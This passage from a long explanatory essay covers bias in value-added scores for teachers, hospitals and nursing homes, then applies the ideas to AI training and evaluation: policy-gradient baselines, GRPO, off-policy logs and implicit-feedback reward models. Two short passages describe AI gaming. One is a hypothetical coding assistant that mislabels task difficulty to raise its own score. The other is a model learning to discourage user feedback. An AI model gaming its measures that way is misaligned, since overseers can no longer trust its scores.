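Rothstein repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got nearly the same result, a slope of 1.03. He then replaced pupils' end-of-year scores with their scores from the year before those teachers taught them. The slope should have been zero, but it was 0.144, with a standard error of 0.021. Grades whose teachers improved had also received better-prepared pupils, which could account for part of the rise in scores. When he measured pupils' gains instead of their final scores, the slope fell to 0.889.

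Chetty and colleagues confirmed the pattern in New York but thought it came from using the same data twice. A teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade may already have taught some of her new pupils, so their prior scores partly reflect her own work. A school-wide shock, such as a disrupted test day, can also affect both the pupils' prior scores and the records used to predict their next teachers' effects.

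Rothstein answered by predicting pupils' scores from facts such as ethnicity and free-lunch status, which neither an earlier teacher nor a bad test day can change. The slope was small (0.035) but nearly four times its standard error, and reusing test data can't explain it. However, similar checks using parents' characteristics found nothing significant in either place.

He traced much of the problem to missing classes. Chetty and colleagues' main analysis left out any teacher who had no results from other years, along with her pupils. Suppose the strongest pupils in a grade usually go to the highest-scoring teacher, and one year that teacher is someone without other results. Omitting her class lowers both the average predicted effect of the grade's teachers and the average score of its pupils. The two fall together even if she had no effect, which raises the slope. Leaving out classes also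 undermines the design, which avoids sorting between classrooms only if it counts every classroom.

When Rothstein included all the classes and treated the unknown teachers as average, the slope was between 0.83 and 0.90, depending on how he adjusted for pupils' preparation. He settled on about 0.85, or forecast bias of 15%. Chetty and colleagues had run a version of this check and got 0.877. They attributed the drop to measurement error, because an excellent teacher who stayed only one year would count as average. When they used only grades with no missing teachers, the slope rose to 0.99. Rothstein objects that fewer than a third of the grades qualify, which makes the estimate imprecise. He also cites Richard Mansfield's study of high-school teachers, in which the slope was 0.832 under the same restriction.

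Rothstein has the better argument about measurement error. Shrinkage predicts that a teacher with no data is average, and errors in a properly shrunken prediction add scatter without flattening the slope. This assumes that her colleagues' scores don't help predict hers, but the scores of teachers in the same school have a correlation of 0.15 to 0.2, so his estimate may be slightly too low.

Bacher-Hicks and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven years of data on more than 58,000 teachers in Los Angeles. Their slope was 1.03, or 0.99 with the missing teachers included, with a margin of about 0.10 either way. The matching figure for North Carolina, 0.94, is within that margin, and New York's 0.88 is just outside it. The slope for prior-year scores was 0.268 at first, but fell to 0.049 when they removed the ways the same data could enter twice. They concluded that little real bias remained.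 But the 0.049 estimate has a margin of 0.11, so the true slope could be as large as the 0.144 Rothstein found in North Carolina.

They also checked whether a teacher's record in other schools predicted her results in her current one. The slope was 0.82 for the extra information from other schools and 1.05 for her record in the same school, and they couldn't rule out that both were really 1. This modestly supports comparing teachers across schools.

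The main estimates of the slope on both sides range from about 0.83 to 1.03 when the baseline includes prior scores, compared with about 0.55 when it doesn't. If Rothstein is right, a district that replaces low-scoring teachers will get about 85% of the improvement it expects. That would rarely change the decision to adopt such a policy, though the consequences for an individual teacher could be more serious.

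### Accurate on average, wrong for individuals

Forecast bias describes the average accuracy of predictions. Unit-level bias is the error that would remain in one teacher's score after unlimited data. A set of scores can have the second without the first, as these four imaginary releases of the coding assistant show:

| Release | True effect | Lasting assignment bias | Score after unlimited data |
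|---|---|---|---|
| W | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| X | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Y | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Z | −3 | +1 | −2 |

In an A/B test, the two releases that scored +2 would average +2, and the two that scored −2 would average −2, so the slope is exactly 1. Yet every score is wrong by a point, and W and X have the same score even though W is 2 points better.

The slope is the covariance between scores and true effects, divided by the variance of the scores. Once noise has gone, a score is the true effect plus the lasting bias, so

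slope = (T + C) / (T + B + 2C)

T is the variance of the true effects, B is the variance of the lasting biases, and C is the covariance between the effects and the biases. In the example, T = 5, B = 1 and C = −1, so the slope is 4/4, or 1. Forecast bias is zero whenever C = −B. The covariance is negative if better units tend to get cases that are harder than the baselines allow for, as when a principal gives the most difficult children to the best teachers.

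Chetty and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say it would be a coincidence, because the two terms would have to cancel exactly. They conclude that scores without forecast bias are unlikely to have unit-level bias. They are right about exact cancellation, but partial cancellation can hide a good deal of bias. Rothstein cites Hedvig Horváth's estimate that the correlation between teachers' true effects and their biases in North Carolina is −0.3. The next table gives the variance of the biases implied by the formula, as a percentage of the variance of true effects.

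| Slope | If the correlation is 0 | If the correlation is −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (Chetty and colleagues) | 3% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.85 (Rothstein) | 18% | 32% |

Even Chetty and colleagues' slope is therefore compatible with a noticeable amount of unit-level bias. Rothstein's own range is 10 to 35%. He adds that his results would allow anything from 4 to 100% if the correlation could take any value. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on this correlation, which researchers can't estimate from staff changes.

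Rothstein first assumes that teachers' scores contain no noise. With a slope of 0.85 and no correlation, more than a quarter of the teachers who score in the bottom tenth don't belong there. With a correlation of −0.3, more than a third don't. If the scores contain a realistic amount of noise and the district averages three years of them, nearly half don't belong there, even with no correlation.

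Noise is the main danger when judging a new teacher, but for a teacher with a long record, bias from the pupils she is usually given may be the larger problem. In the earlier New York figures for middle-school mathematics, the noise variance for a single class of 25 is about 1.2 times the variance of true effects. Averaging over several classes divides that noise variance by the number of classes, so after about seven classes it falls to 18% of the variance of true effects, the level of bias that Rothstein's slope implies without any correlation.

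### School lotteries

Admission lotteries offer a similar check on the value-added scores of whole schools. When a popular school admits pupils by lot, winners and losers are alike on average, so a later difference in their test scores shows the effect of being offered a place. Joshua Angrist, Peter Hull, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters compared the value-added scores of Boston schools with results from such lotteries.

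Rothstein reports that they found a slope of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.08. This is almost the same as his figure for teachers, although the margin of error just includes 1. They then used a more powerful test and found lasting bias in some schools' scores. They estimated a correlation of −0.35 between schools' true effects and biases, which is close to Horváth's figure for teachers but has a large standard error.

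Other lotteries have given more favourable results. According to Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, David Deming found that school scores in Charlotte, North Carolina, were unbiased predictors of lottery results. Two studies of Boston charter schools found similar effects whether the researchers compared lottery winners with losers or adjusted statistically for pupils' characteristics. But an accurate estimate for charter schools as a group doesn't rule out errors for individual schools, for the same reason as in the example of the four releases.

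### What teachers know that test scores miss

The case for prior scores assumes that they contain most of what schools know about a child. *The Role of Teacher Private Information in Predicting Student Test Scores* (Aucejo, Gok Karci and Ugalde Araya, 2026) tested this with records from North Carolina. Between 2007 and 2011, teachers there rated each pupil's mastery of the subject from 1 to 4 on the day of the state test, before seeing the result. The test used the same four levels, and in nearly 40% of cases the teacher's rating differed from the pupil's result.

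Those differences helped to predict how the pupil did a year later, usually with another teacher, even after adjusting for prior scores and the other usual facts, so they weren't merely mistakes. In mathematics, they explained more of the variation in later scores than sex, race, poverty, special education and English-learner status combined. Ratings and test results disagreed more often for Black pupils, poorer pupils, English learners and pupils in special education, so teachers who have many such pupils may have the least accurate baselines.

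Leaving a predictor of learning out of the baseline biases a teacher's score only if some teachers regularly get pupils whom the test underrates or overrates. Aucejo and colleagues found signs of this, because teachers' value-added scores were correlated with the ratings when the baseline omitted those ratings. Adding the ratings to the baseline changed which teachers scored lowest. Of those in the bottom 5% under the usual baseline, 67.4% in mathematics and 63% in reading stayed there.

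The two sets of scores could agree closely despite the turnover. If scores follow a bell curve, two sets with a correlation of about 0.92 would agree on only about two-thirds of the bottom 5%, because many of the teachers in it are close to the cut-off. The turnover also doesn't show which list is right. Some of the ratings' predictive power may come from correcting for a pupil's bad day on the previous test, which would otherwise make the next teacher's baseline too low. If such pupils are spread evenly among teachers over the years, these errors will average out. A district could find out which baseline is better by assigning classes at random and seeing which set of scores predicts the results more accurately.

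## Whether risk adjustment makes hospitals comparable

School baselines work mainly because they include earlier test scores. When Chetty and colleagues left those scores out and kept every other control, forecast bias rose to 45%. Hospitals are in a similar position because survival, the outcome patients care about most, has no earlier result to adjust for.

### How the score works

A hospital's risk-adjusted death rate compares how many of its patients died, usually within 30 days of admission, with how many would have died at an average hospital treating the same patients. *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* (Doyle, Graves and Gruber, 2019) describes the usual method, in which statisticians fit a logistic regression to national records to estimate each patient's odds of dying. Each recorded fact about the patient multiplies those odds.

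Suppose a 75-year-old with pneumonia and no other recorded illness has a 10% chance of dying, or odds of 1 to 9. If heart failure doubles the odds, a similar patient with heart failure has odds of 2 to 9, or an 18% chance. If kidney disease doubles them again, the odds are 4 to 9 and the chance is 31%. Adding up these chances for all the hospital's patients gives its expected number of deaths. If the model expects 50 deaths and 55 patients die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.1. Multiplying that ratio by a national death rate of 12% gives the hospital an adjusted rate of 13.2%, before any shrinkage. Readmission scores work the same way, but count only patients who left the hospital alive.

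In its baseline, Medicare includes age, sex and the illnesses listed in billing records. It deliberately leaves out race and income so that the scores don't hide worse care for Black or poor patients.

The score compares each hospital with an average one, which can mislead a patient choosing between two. Doyle and colleagues give an example of two hospitals that provide identical care. Both readmit 5% of healthy patients and 30% of sick ones, while the national model predicts 5% and 20%. If 80% of the first hospital's patients are healthy, it readmits 10% overall against an expected 8%, a ratio of 1.25. If only 20% of the second hospital's patients are healthy, it readmits 25% against an expected 17%, a ratio of 1.47. The second hospital looks worse, although any given patient would do equally well at either.

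### Why health care is harder than schooling

Value-added models judge teachers against a baseline of last year's state test, which measures much the same skill as this year's and which the child took before meeting the new teacher. A hospital's baseline has to rely on facts that predict health outcomes only weakly. For example, two patients with pneumonia and the same list of illnesses may arrive in very different condition. In Kaiser Permanente (2019), Dr. Escobar, one of its researchers, calls adjusting for only age, sex and coded illnesses "inadequate". Kaiser's hospitals in Northern California use their electronic records to calculate every adult inpatient's severity of illness each hour.

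Hospitals also record many of the diagnoses used to calculate their own baselines. If badly run hospitals keep poor records, their patients will look healthier than they are, which will make the hospitals look even worse than they are.

Patients or their doctors may also choose a hospital for its quality. If the sickest people go to the best hospitals, those hospitals will score too low. *Bayesian Inference for Hospital Quality in a Selection Model* analyzes data on 74,848 Medicare patients with pneumonia, admitted to 114 hospitals in Los Angeles County between 1989 and 1992. It reports that patients who were sicker than their records showed went disproportionately to high-quality hospitals.

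In *Estimating the quality of care in hospitals using instrumental variables*, Gowrisankaran and Town used where patients lived to estimate how well hospitals in Southern California treated pneumonia. Patients tend to use a nearby hospital, and their distance from it probably has little to do with how severe their pneumonia is. The resulting estimates differed markedly from conventional ones.

### When the ambulance decides

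In many American cities, several ambulance companies serve the same streets. Dispatchers may rotate among them or send whichever is closest, and the companies favour different hospitals. In New York, fire-department ambulances took patients who lived in the same postcode as a public hospital to that hospital 64% of the time, while private non-profit ambulances did so only 29% of the time. *Measuring Returns to Hospital Care* (Doyle, Graves and colleagues, 2015) had already used such differences to test whether hospitals that Medicare pays more get better results.

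Doyle, Graves and Gruber used differences between ambulance companies to test Medicare's quality scores for hospitals. They studied 546,700 emergencies between 2008 and 2012, involving conditions such as strokes and broken thigh bones that leave patients little choice about going to hospital. For each patient, they calculated the average score of the hospitals where the same ambulance company took its other patients. They then compared patients with different averages whom ambulance companies had picked up in the same postcode and from the same kind of place, such as a home or a nursing home.

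The table shows the difference in outcomes, in percentage points, between a hospital with a good score and one with a score two standard deviations worse. Two standard deviations equal 2.6 percentage points in the published death rate and 3.0 in the published readmission rate.

| Score and outcome | Ordinary comparison | Ambulance comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Death-rate score, deaths within 30 days | 1.1 | 2.1 |
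| Death-rate score, deaths within a year | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Readmission score, readmissions within 30 days | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Patients taken by ambulance to a hospital with a worse score had worse outcomes. The ambulance estimates are about twice as large as the ordinary ones, which would make sense if better-scoring hospitals get patients who are sicker than their records show. But the ambulance estimate of 2.1 has a standard error of 0.8, so its difference from the ordinary estimate of 1.1 could be due to chance.

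The researchers' other measures give more evidence of sorting. One is how often hospitals gave recommended treatments. In the ordinary comparison, hospitals that did well on this measure had a one-year death rate only 0.4 percentage points lower, but in the ambulance comparison it was 3.8 points lower, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. This also gives some support to judging work by how it is done rather than by its outcome.

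The study's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the published scores exaggerate differences between hospitals. Hospitals whose published death rates differed by 2.6 points differed by 2.1 points in actual deaths, which gives a slope of about 0.8, plus or minus about 0.6. The published and actual rates also cover different patients, because Medicare based the scores on three conditions and the study used 29.

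The readmission result is less secure. An earlier abstract from the project, *Measuring The Quality of Hospital Quality Assessment*, reported that readmission scores were at best weakly predictive. A hospital's readmission score can also improve when more of its patients die, since those patients can't be readmitted. Patients taken to hospitals with high death rates had slightly fewer readmissions, but this result was only marginally significant and didn't hold up well in other checks.

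The Incidental Economist's *Good quasi-randomness is hard to find* questions whether ambulances assign patients at random. Hospitals might influence ambulance crews to bring them richer patients, who would probably do better anyway. Doyle and colleagues found that patients' ages and recorded illnesses were nearly the same whichever hospitals the ambulance company favoured, though journey length and onboard equipment differed slightly. This makes large differences in health less likely, but doesn't rule out differences in wealth. The results also apply only to emergencies, and the study's patients represent about 14% of Medicare's hospital admissions.

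Hull (2018), in *Estimating Hospital Quality with Quasi-experimental Data*, used ambulance assignment to improve the scores. Estimates for individual hospitals based only on this assignment are very noisy, so Hull combined them with the hospitals' risk-adjusted scores, much as Walters combines ordinary scores with randomised ones. If payment schemes that reward quality used the improved scores, they would benefit largely the same types of hospital but move more money between them.

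Hull also found that patients tended to reach hospitals that suited them, which limits how much a single score can help them choose. Suppose one hospital loses 10% of its stroke patients and 16% of its heart-attack patients, and the rates are reversed at another. If each patient already goes to the more suitable hospital, 10% die. With equal numbers of stroke and heart-attack patients, sending everyone to either hospital would raise this to 13%.

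### When a hospital closes

*Are Hospital Quality Indicators Causal?* (Chandra, Dalton and Staiger, 2023) uses a test much like Chetty and colleagues' study of teachers who changed schools. When a hospital closes, its patients have to go elsewhere, whatever their reasons for choosing it. Suppose a hospital treated 17% of a postcode's patients, and its predicted death rate was 5 percentage points higher than the average of the other hospitals those patients used. If the prediction is right, the death rate among the postcode's patients should fall by 0.17 × 5, or 0.85 percentage points, after the hospital closes.

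The researchers used records of more than 30 million Medicare patients with five common conditions, and 754 closures. They predicted each hospital's quality from other years' data and from its number of patients, so their scores were somewhat better than Medicare's own. The forecast bias was:

| Outcome | With risk adjustment | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | about 7% | 40% |
| Readmissions | about 7% | 30% |
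| Costs and length of stay | about 40% | 50% |

For deaths and readmissions, the margins of error are wide and include zero bias. Even so, risk adjustment did much better than the school comparison would suggest. One possible reason is that many emergency patients go to a nearby hospital, whereas a principal can deliberately choose each child's class. Chandra and colleagues' main results compare hospital closures within the same region, so they provide little evidence about whether a hospital in Florida is better than one in Oregon.

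Although the average bias is small, the errors for individual hospitals could still be large, as with teachers, especially if better hospitals get sicker patients, which the Los Angeles pneumonia study found. With a slope of 0.93 and no correlation between quality and bias, the variance of hospitals' biases would be about 8% of the variance of their true effects. If the correlation were −0.3, as Horváth estimated for teachers, the figure would be about 20%.

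Evidence from Austria also suggests caution in judging individual hospitals by risk-adjusted results. In Upper Austria, one or two hospitals take most of each day's patients on a rotating schedule, so the hospital an emergency patient goes to depends largely on the day they fall ill. *Evaluating Hospital Performance* uses records from 2005 to 2018 to compare estimates based on this schedule with risk-adjusted estimates, and reports substantial differences. Some of these differences may be noise, because estimates that use only near-random assignment are usually less precise.

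### Nursing homes measure health twice

Nursing homes have a measure closer to a school's earlier test score. American homes must assess every patient's physical and mental health on admission, and during the study period they also had to reassess Medicare patients at about day 30. In *Producing Health*, Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2025) used the change between these two assessments to estimate each home's value-added. They had data on 6.2 million stays at 13,996 homes.

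An index combines the health measures to estimate a patient's chance of going home within a week of the second assessment. The average home raised this chance by 4.9 percentage points over the month. A home at the 90th percentile added 5.6 points more than one at the 10th, roughly equivalent to discharging a patient in the same state of health almost a week sooner.

Even with an earlier measurement of each patient, Einav and colleagues had to correct for who chose which nursing home, and they used distance to do it. If someone passes several nearby homes to reach a distant one, something missing from the records probably influenced the choice. Their model estimates this hidden factor and adjusts for it, assuming that distance affects patients' progress only by changing which home they enter.

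Einav and colleagues also had to correct for patients who left before the second assessment, so they model each home's discharge decisions. If a home sends its fastest-recovering patients back to their families on day 20, only the slower ones are left to assess on day 30, and the home's measured average improvement is lower than the true average.

The value-added estimates for nursing homes had a correlation of only 0.23 with Medicare's five-star ratings, which use information from inspections and from the homes themselves. The ratings cover things other than recovery, and the value-added estimates rest on assumptions too, so the low correlation doesn't show that the ratings are wrong. But families who choose a home by its stars can't expect much guidance about recovery.

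One score per nursing home also hides differences in how much the home helps different patients. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Differences in Nursing Home Value Added*, estimate that Black patients receive about 30% less value-added than white patients. Most of the gap is between similar patients in the same home.

The main weakness of this baseline is that the home does the admission assessment itself. If its staff rate new patients 2 points too low on the health index and rate them correctly a month later, the home's value-added will look 2 points higher than it is. That is more than a third of the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

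### Regions that test more record sicker patients

A baseline can be wrong even if doctors record every diagnosis honestly. Doctors who order more tests find more illnesses, so their patients look sicker in their records. *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (Song, Skinner and colleagues, 2010) measured this effect by following 51,914 Medicare patients who moved between American regions. It sorted the regions into five groups by Medicare spending on people in their last six months of life, a measure of how intensively doctors there practised.

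Patients who started in the same group of regions generally had similar numbers of diagnoses before they moved, wherever they were going, but the numbers diverged afterwards. Among people who started in the least intensive group, average diagnoses rose by 62% for those who moved within the group and by 101% for those who moved to a more intensive one. Each step up in intensity added 5.9% to the risk score that Medicare uses to adjust payments. At that rate, moving from the least to the most intensive group would make the same person look about a quarter sicker.

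*NEJM*, a Health Imaging news report on the study, says that people who moved to more intensive regions had no apparent survival benefit, which suggests that the extra diagnoses did not lead to better treatment.

To see how this affects a hospital's score, suppose two hospitals, North and South, each treat 1,000 equally sick patients, 400 of whom have heart failure, and 130 patients die at each. The national model predicts that 10% of patients without a recorded diagnosis of heart failure will die, and 20% of patients with one. North tests thoroughly and records all 400 cases, while South records only 200.

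| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of heart failure | 400 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | 600 × 10% + 400 × 20% = 140 | 800 × 10% + 200 × 20% = 120 |
| Actual deaths | 130 | 130 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 0.93 | 1.08 |
| Adjusted death rate, if the national rate is 13% | 12.1% | 14.1% |

North appears better than average and South worse, although they had the same patients and the same results. The 2-point gap is large compared with the standard deviation of the published death rates in Doyle and colleagues' data, which was 1.3 points.

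The scores can't show which baseline is wrong. If the model's 20% comes from hospitals that record every case, North's baseline is right and South's is too low. If the 20% comes from hospitals that record only severe cases, North's baseline is too high, because it assigns mild cases the risk of severe ones.

### Who writes the baseline

The safest facts to include in a hospital's baseline are those it can't influence, such as a patient's age. Illnesses that other doctors recorded in the year before admission are also fairly safe, and Doyle and colleagues used these to compare the health of their ambulance patients. Diagnoses that the hospital makes during the stay are riskier because they depend on how hard its doctors look, and they may include complications that its own care caused.

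Using earlier records from other doctors doesn't completely solve the problem. In a region where doctors all test heavily, those records will make patients look sicker too. However, two hospitals in the same region will usually draw on records from many of the same doctors, so a comparison between them will be less biased than one between hospitals in different regions.

Anyone building a new score should therefore prefer a baseline measured before the work began by someone other than the party being scored. In the running example, the usual keep rates for easy and hard tasks are 40 points apart. Suppose half the tasks are easy and the coding assistant rates their difficulty itself. If a release labels one easy task in ten as hard, it mislabels 5% of all tasks. This lowers its baseline by 0.05 × 40, or 2 points, and raises its score by the same amount, which equals the standard deviation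 of true quality between releases. If the project's maintainers rate each task before they know which release will do it, a release can't gain those points by mislabelling tasks.

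## Where assignment bias enters AI outcome data

A principal forming classes knows things about the children that aren't in the records, whereas a language model has no information about a developer beyond the prompt. The model calculates a probability for each possible response and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two developers who send the same prompt have the same chance of getting each response, even if they differ in patience or skill. Each prompt is therefore a small randomised trial of the model's possible responses, which schools can rarely run with teachers.

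### Why a baseline can't bias training

Policy-gradient training multiplies the reward minus the baseline by ∇ log π(y | x), the direction that makes response y to prompt x more likely. Suppose the trainer fixes the baseline b before the model responds. On average, the baseline then contributes

b × Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

where the sums cover all possible responses. The first step works because ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π. The last works because the probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues prove a general version, in which the average update is correct as long as each baseline is independent of the response it judges.

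The baseline doesn't have to be accurate, and the trainer doesn't have to know anything about the user. Suppose the coding assistant follows a project's naming style in half its edits. Patient developers keep 92% of the edits that follow the style and 90% of the others, while impatient developers keep 52% and 50%. The two types are equally common, and the trainer can't tell them apart. If one weight in the model controls how often it follows the style, ∇ log π is +0.5 for an edit that does and −0.5 for one that doesn't. The average keep rates are 72% and 70%, so the average update is

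0.5 × 0.5 × (0.72 − b) − 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.70 − b) = 0.005

for any value of b. The baseline affects only the noise. The variance of a single update is about 0.18 with no baseline and 0.05 with a baseline of 0.71. If the trainer could recognise patient developers and give each type its own baseline, the variance would fall a little further, to 0.04. In New York's schools, leaving prior scores out of the baseline caused serious bias. Here, leaving out patience costs only some precision.

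The training update is correct for the people who sent the prompts but may not be for others. If most of the assistant's users are beginners, it will learn to write the kinds of responses that beginners keep.

### Baselines that use later information

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the response. Suppose developers keep 80% of edits that compile and 20% of edits that don't, and the trainer uses these two figures as baselines. Edits written one way compile 90% of the time and edits written another way compile 70% of the time, so developers keep 74% and 62% of them. The average residual is zero for both, because the baseline already accounts for whether an edit compiles. Training therefore doesn't favor the better way.

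Some popular training methods break the rule less severely. GRPO compares each response's reward with an average that includes that same reward. With four responses per prompt, this shrinks the average update to three-quarters of its proper length without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, which is about 0.3 if the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.5 if it succeeds half the time. The easier prompt therefore gets about 1.7 times the weight it should, relative to the harder one. Zeng and colleagues leave out this division, citing evidence that it biases training without improving results.

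### Later turns in a conversation

In a long session, the model's earlier answers affect how hard later tasks are. Suppose the assistant reorganises a file badly, and the developer doesn't notice and keeps the edit. The mess lowers the chance of success on each of the next three tasks from 80% to 50%. A baseline that accounts for the state of the code will be 50% for those tasks, so the three later edits will score about zero on average. The first edit gets full credit for being kept, although it reduced the expected number of successful later edits by 0.9.

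A response can affect later turns, so the trainer can credit it with all the rewards that follow it in the session. The baseline can still use everything that happened before the response, because the response can't change it. To compare two releases, the company should assign each user to one release for the whole test and count outcomes across all of that user's sessions. If it switched releases between turns, one release's outcomes would be affected by problems the other had caused.

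### When users or software choose the model

Random sampling makes responses from one model comparable, but it doesn't determine which model gets which task. A baseline for task difficulty can correct for differences in task mix, but not if people choose a model for reasons the baseline misses.

For example, suppose developers try a fast model first and pass its failures to a slower model that is equally good. Both models have an 80% chance of success on half the hard tasks and a 20% chance on the other half, so the baseline for hard tasks is 50%. Four-fifths of the fast model's failures are tasks with a 20% chance of success. If the two models' attempts are independent, the slower model succeeds on 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20, or 32%, of the hard tasks it receives. It scores 18 points below its baseline however much data the company collects.

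A company that uses software to route tasks can avoid this problem by assigning them partly at random and recording the probabilities. Suppose a router sends release B 80% of hard tasks and 20% of easy ones, and sends the rest to release A. As before, A's keep rates are 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, and B's are 2 percentage points higher on each.

| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
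| Easy tasks received | 800 | 200 |
| Hard tasks received | 200 | 800 |
| Raw keep rate | 82% | 60% |
| Weighted keep rate | 70% | 72% |

The weighted rate counts each outcome in inverse proportion to the chance that the task would go to that release. Each of B's easy tasks counts 1/0.2, or 5 times, and each hard task counts 1/0.8, or 1.25 times. The analyst doesn't need to know what information the router used, as long as it recorded its probabilities correctly. But every task must have some chance of going to either release. If the router always sends the hardest tasks to B, no weighting can show how A would have done on them. Weighting also reduces precision, because a few outcomes count heavily. B's 1,000 outcomes here give about the same precision as 640 equally weighted ones.

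An A/B test is the simplest case, because every user has the same known chance of getting each version. The comparison is valid only if one user's version doesn't affect another user's results. If developers from both groups share a codebase, cleaner edits from version B will make version A's tasks easier and shrink the measured gap, so the company should assign each team a single version. An A/B test also can't show whether the outcome was worth measuring, a problem OpenAI ran into with a GPT-4o update in 2025.

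### Learning from another model's logs

Companies often want to train a new model on records of how users reacted to an old one. The earlier proof then no longer applies, because the old model produced responses in different proportions. Suppose it followed the naming style in 80% of its edits, whereas the new model does so in half. Developers keep 70% of both kinds, so there is no reason to prefer either. The average update is

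0.8 × 0.5 × (0.7 − b) − 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.7 − b) = 0.3 × (0.7 − b)

With a baseline of 0.5, this is +0.06, so the inaccurate baseline now biases the model towards the style, twelve times as strongly as the real 2-point advantage pushed it in the earlier example. With a baseline of 0.9, it is −0.06, which biases the model equally strongly against the style.

The trainer can correct this by weighting each logged response by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Here the weights are 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2, which bring the average update back to zero. But the weights can become extreme for long responses. If the new model is 5% more likely to choose each of 200 words, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a few responses will dominate the training.

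Often the old probabilities are not available. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their method gives the model being trained the user's next message, such as a complaint that the answer was too long, and has it recalculate the probability of each word in the logged answer. Training then makes the model more likely to use words whose probability rose and less likely to use words whose probability fell. The researchers acknowledge that the method is biased when another model wrote the answers. They tried estimating the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logs, but this made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

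The training still helped on most benchmarks. After training on 14,000 conversations chosen because they contained feedback, Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse at maths and coding. A biased update can therefore be useful, but these benchmarks don't measure whether the models moved towards what the original users wanted.

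The data also lacked many users' reactions. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the selected collection ended after one answer, and Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop them because their method needs a next message. Some of those users presumably left because they were satisfied and others because they had given up.

### Feedback that arrives only for some responses

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study this problem for feedback such as copying an answer. They write the observed outcome as a product of two things that are each 1 or 0:

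copied = liked × acted

A user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act, so a user who doesn't copy it may still have liked it. People often copy factual answers into documents, for example, but rarely copy a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it.

Missing feedback does little harm if the chance that a user acts depends only on the prompt. Every response to that prompt then loses the same share of its reward, so the update is smaller but points in the right direction. Missing feedback does more harm when the response changes the chance that the user acts. Suppose users like 80% of plain explanations and 70% of code snippets, but copy only 30% of the explanations they like and 60% of the snippets they like. The copy rates are then 24% and 42%, so a model trained on copying will produce more snippets, although users like them less.

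Wang, Yang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains two estimators, one for the chance that a user likes a response and one for the chance that the user acts. Suppose the current estimates for a response are 80% and 30%, and the user didn't copy it. There are three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Chance before seeing the outcome | Chance given no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it but didn't act | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 74% |
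| Disliked it, would have acted if satisfied | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 8% |
| Disliked it and wouldn't have acted anyway | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 18% |

The method counts the response as 74% liked and 26% disliked, rather than as disliked. It then updates both estimators and repeats the process. The liking estimator becomes the reward model, which scores responses during later training.

Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the estimated chances of these explanations are correct. That is a strong assumption, because the data show only the product of two probabilities: that a user likes a response, and that a user who likes it copies it. A copy rate of 24% could mean that 80% of users like a response and 30% of those copy it, or that 30% like it and 80% of those copy it. ImplicitRM's equations treat the two probabilities identically, so something else must distinguish them, such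 as the estimators' starting values or the language model they are built on.

The researchers tested the method on three public datasets in which people or AI models had rated AI responses for helpfulness, overall quality or harm. They hid most of the ratings by simulating which users would act, trained reward models on the rest, and compared the results with the real ratings. The table shows the share of the variance in the ratings that each method explained.

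| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all missing feedback as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Weight by the estimated chance of acting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best existing method on that dataset | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone did worse than no correction on HelpSteer because it still counted uncopied responses as disliked. ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, it led the uncorrected method by about 0.65 when a tenth of liked responses drew feedback, and by 0.10 when nine-tenths did. An AI judge also rated Qwen2.5-7B safer after training with ImplicitRM (0.93 on a safety test) than after training with the uncorrected rewards (0.84).

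These results show that the correction can work on simulated data, which is an easier test than real use. In the simulation, the chance of acting depended on the true rating, but in the researchers' example it depends on the type of conversation. The researchers also assume that people copy only responses they like, though someone may copy an answer by accident or to complain about it. A model could also learn to discourage feedback, which would be gaming rather than assignment bias.

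More data on users' actions may not settle what they want. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, but sometimes misjudges them. Suppose a developer recognises 90% of an assistant's successes and mistakes half its failures for successes. An assistant that works 60% of the time then seems to work 74% of the time (0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 40). The developer's choices will follow the same pattern as those of a developer who judges every result correctly and whose assistant does work 74% of the time, so nobody can tell the two developers apart from their choices.

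Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by deliberately making an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on the option, while one who explains away bad results will stay with it. But the test can't detect every fixed bias. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will see a run of failures just as an unbiased user would. Few companies would want to break their own product to run the test.

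### Meta's advertising model

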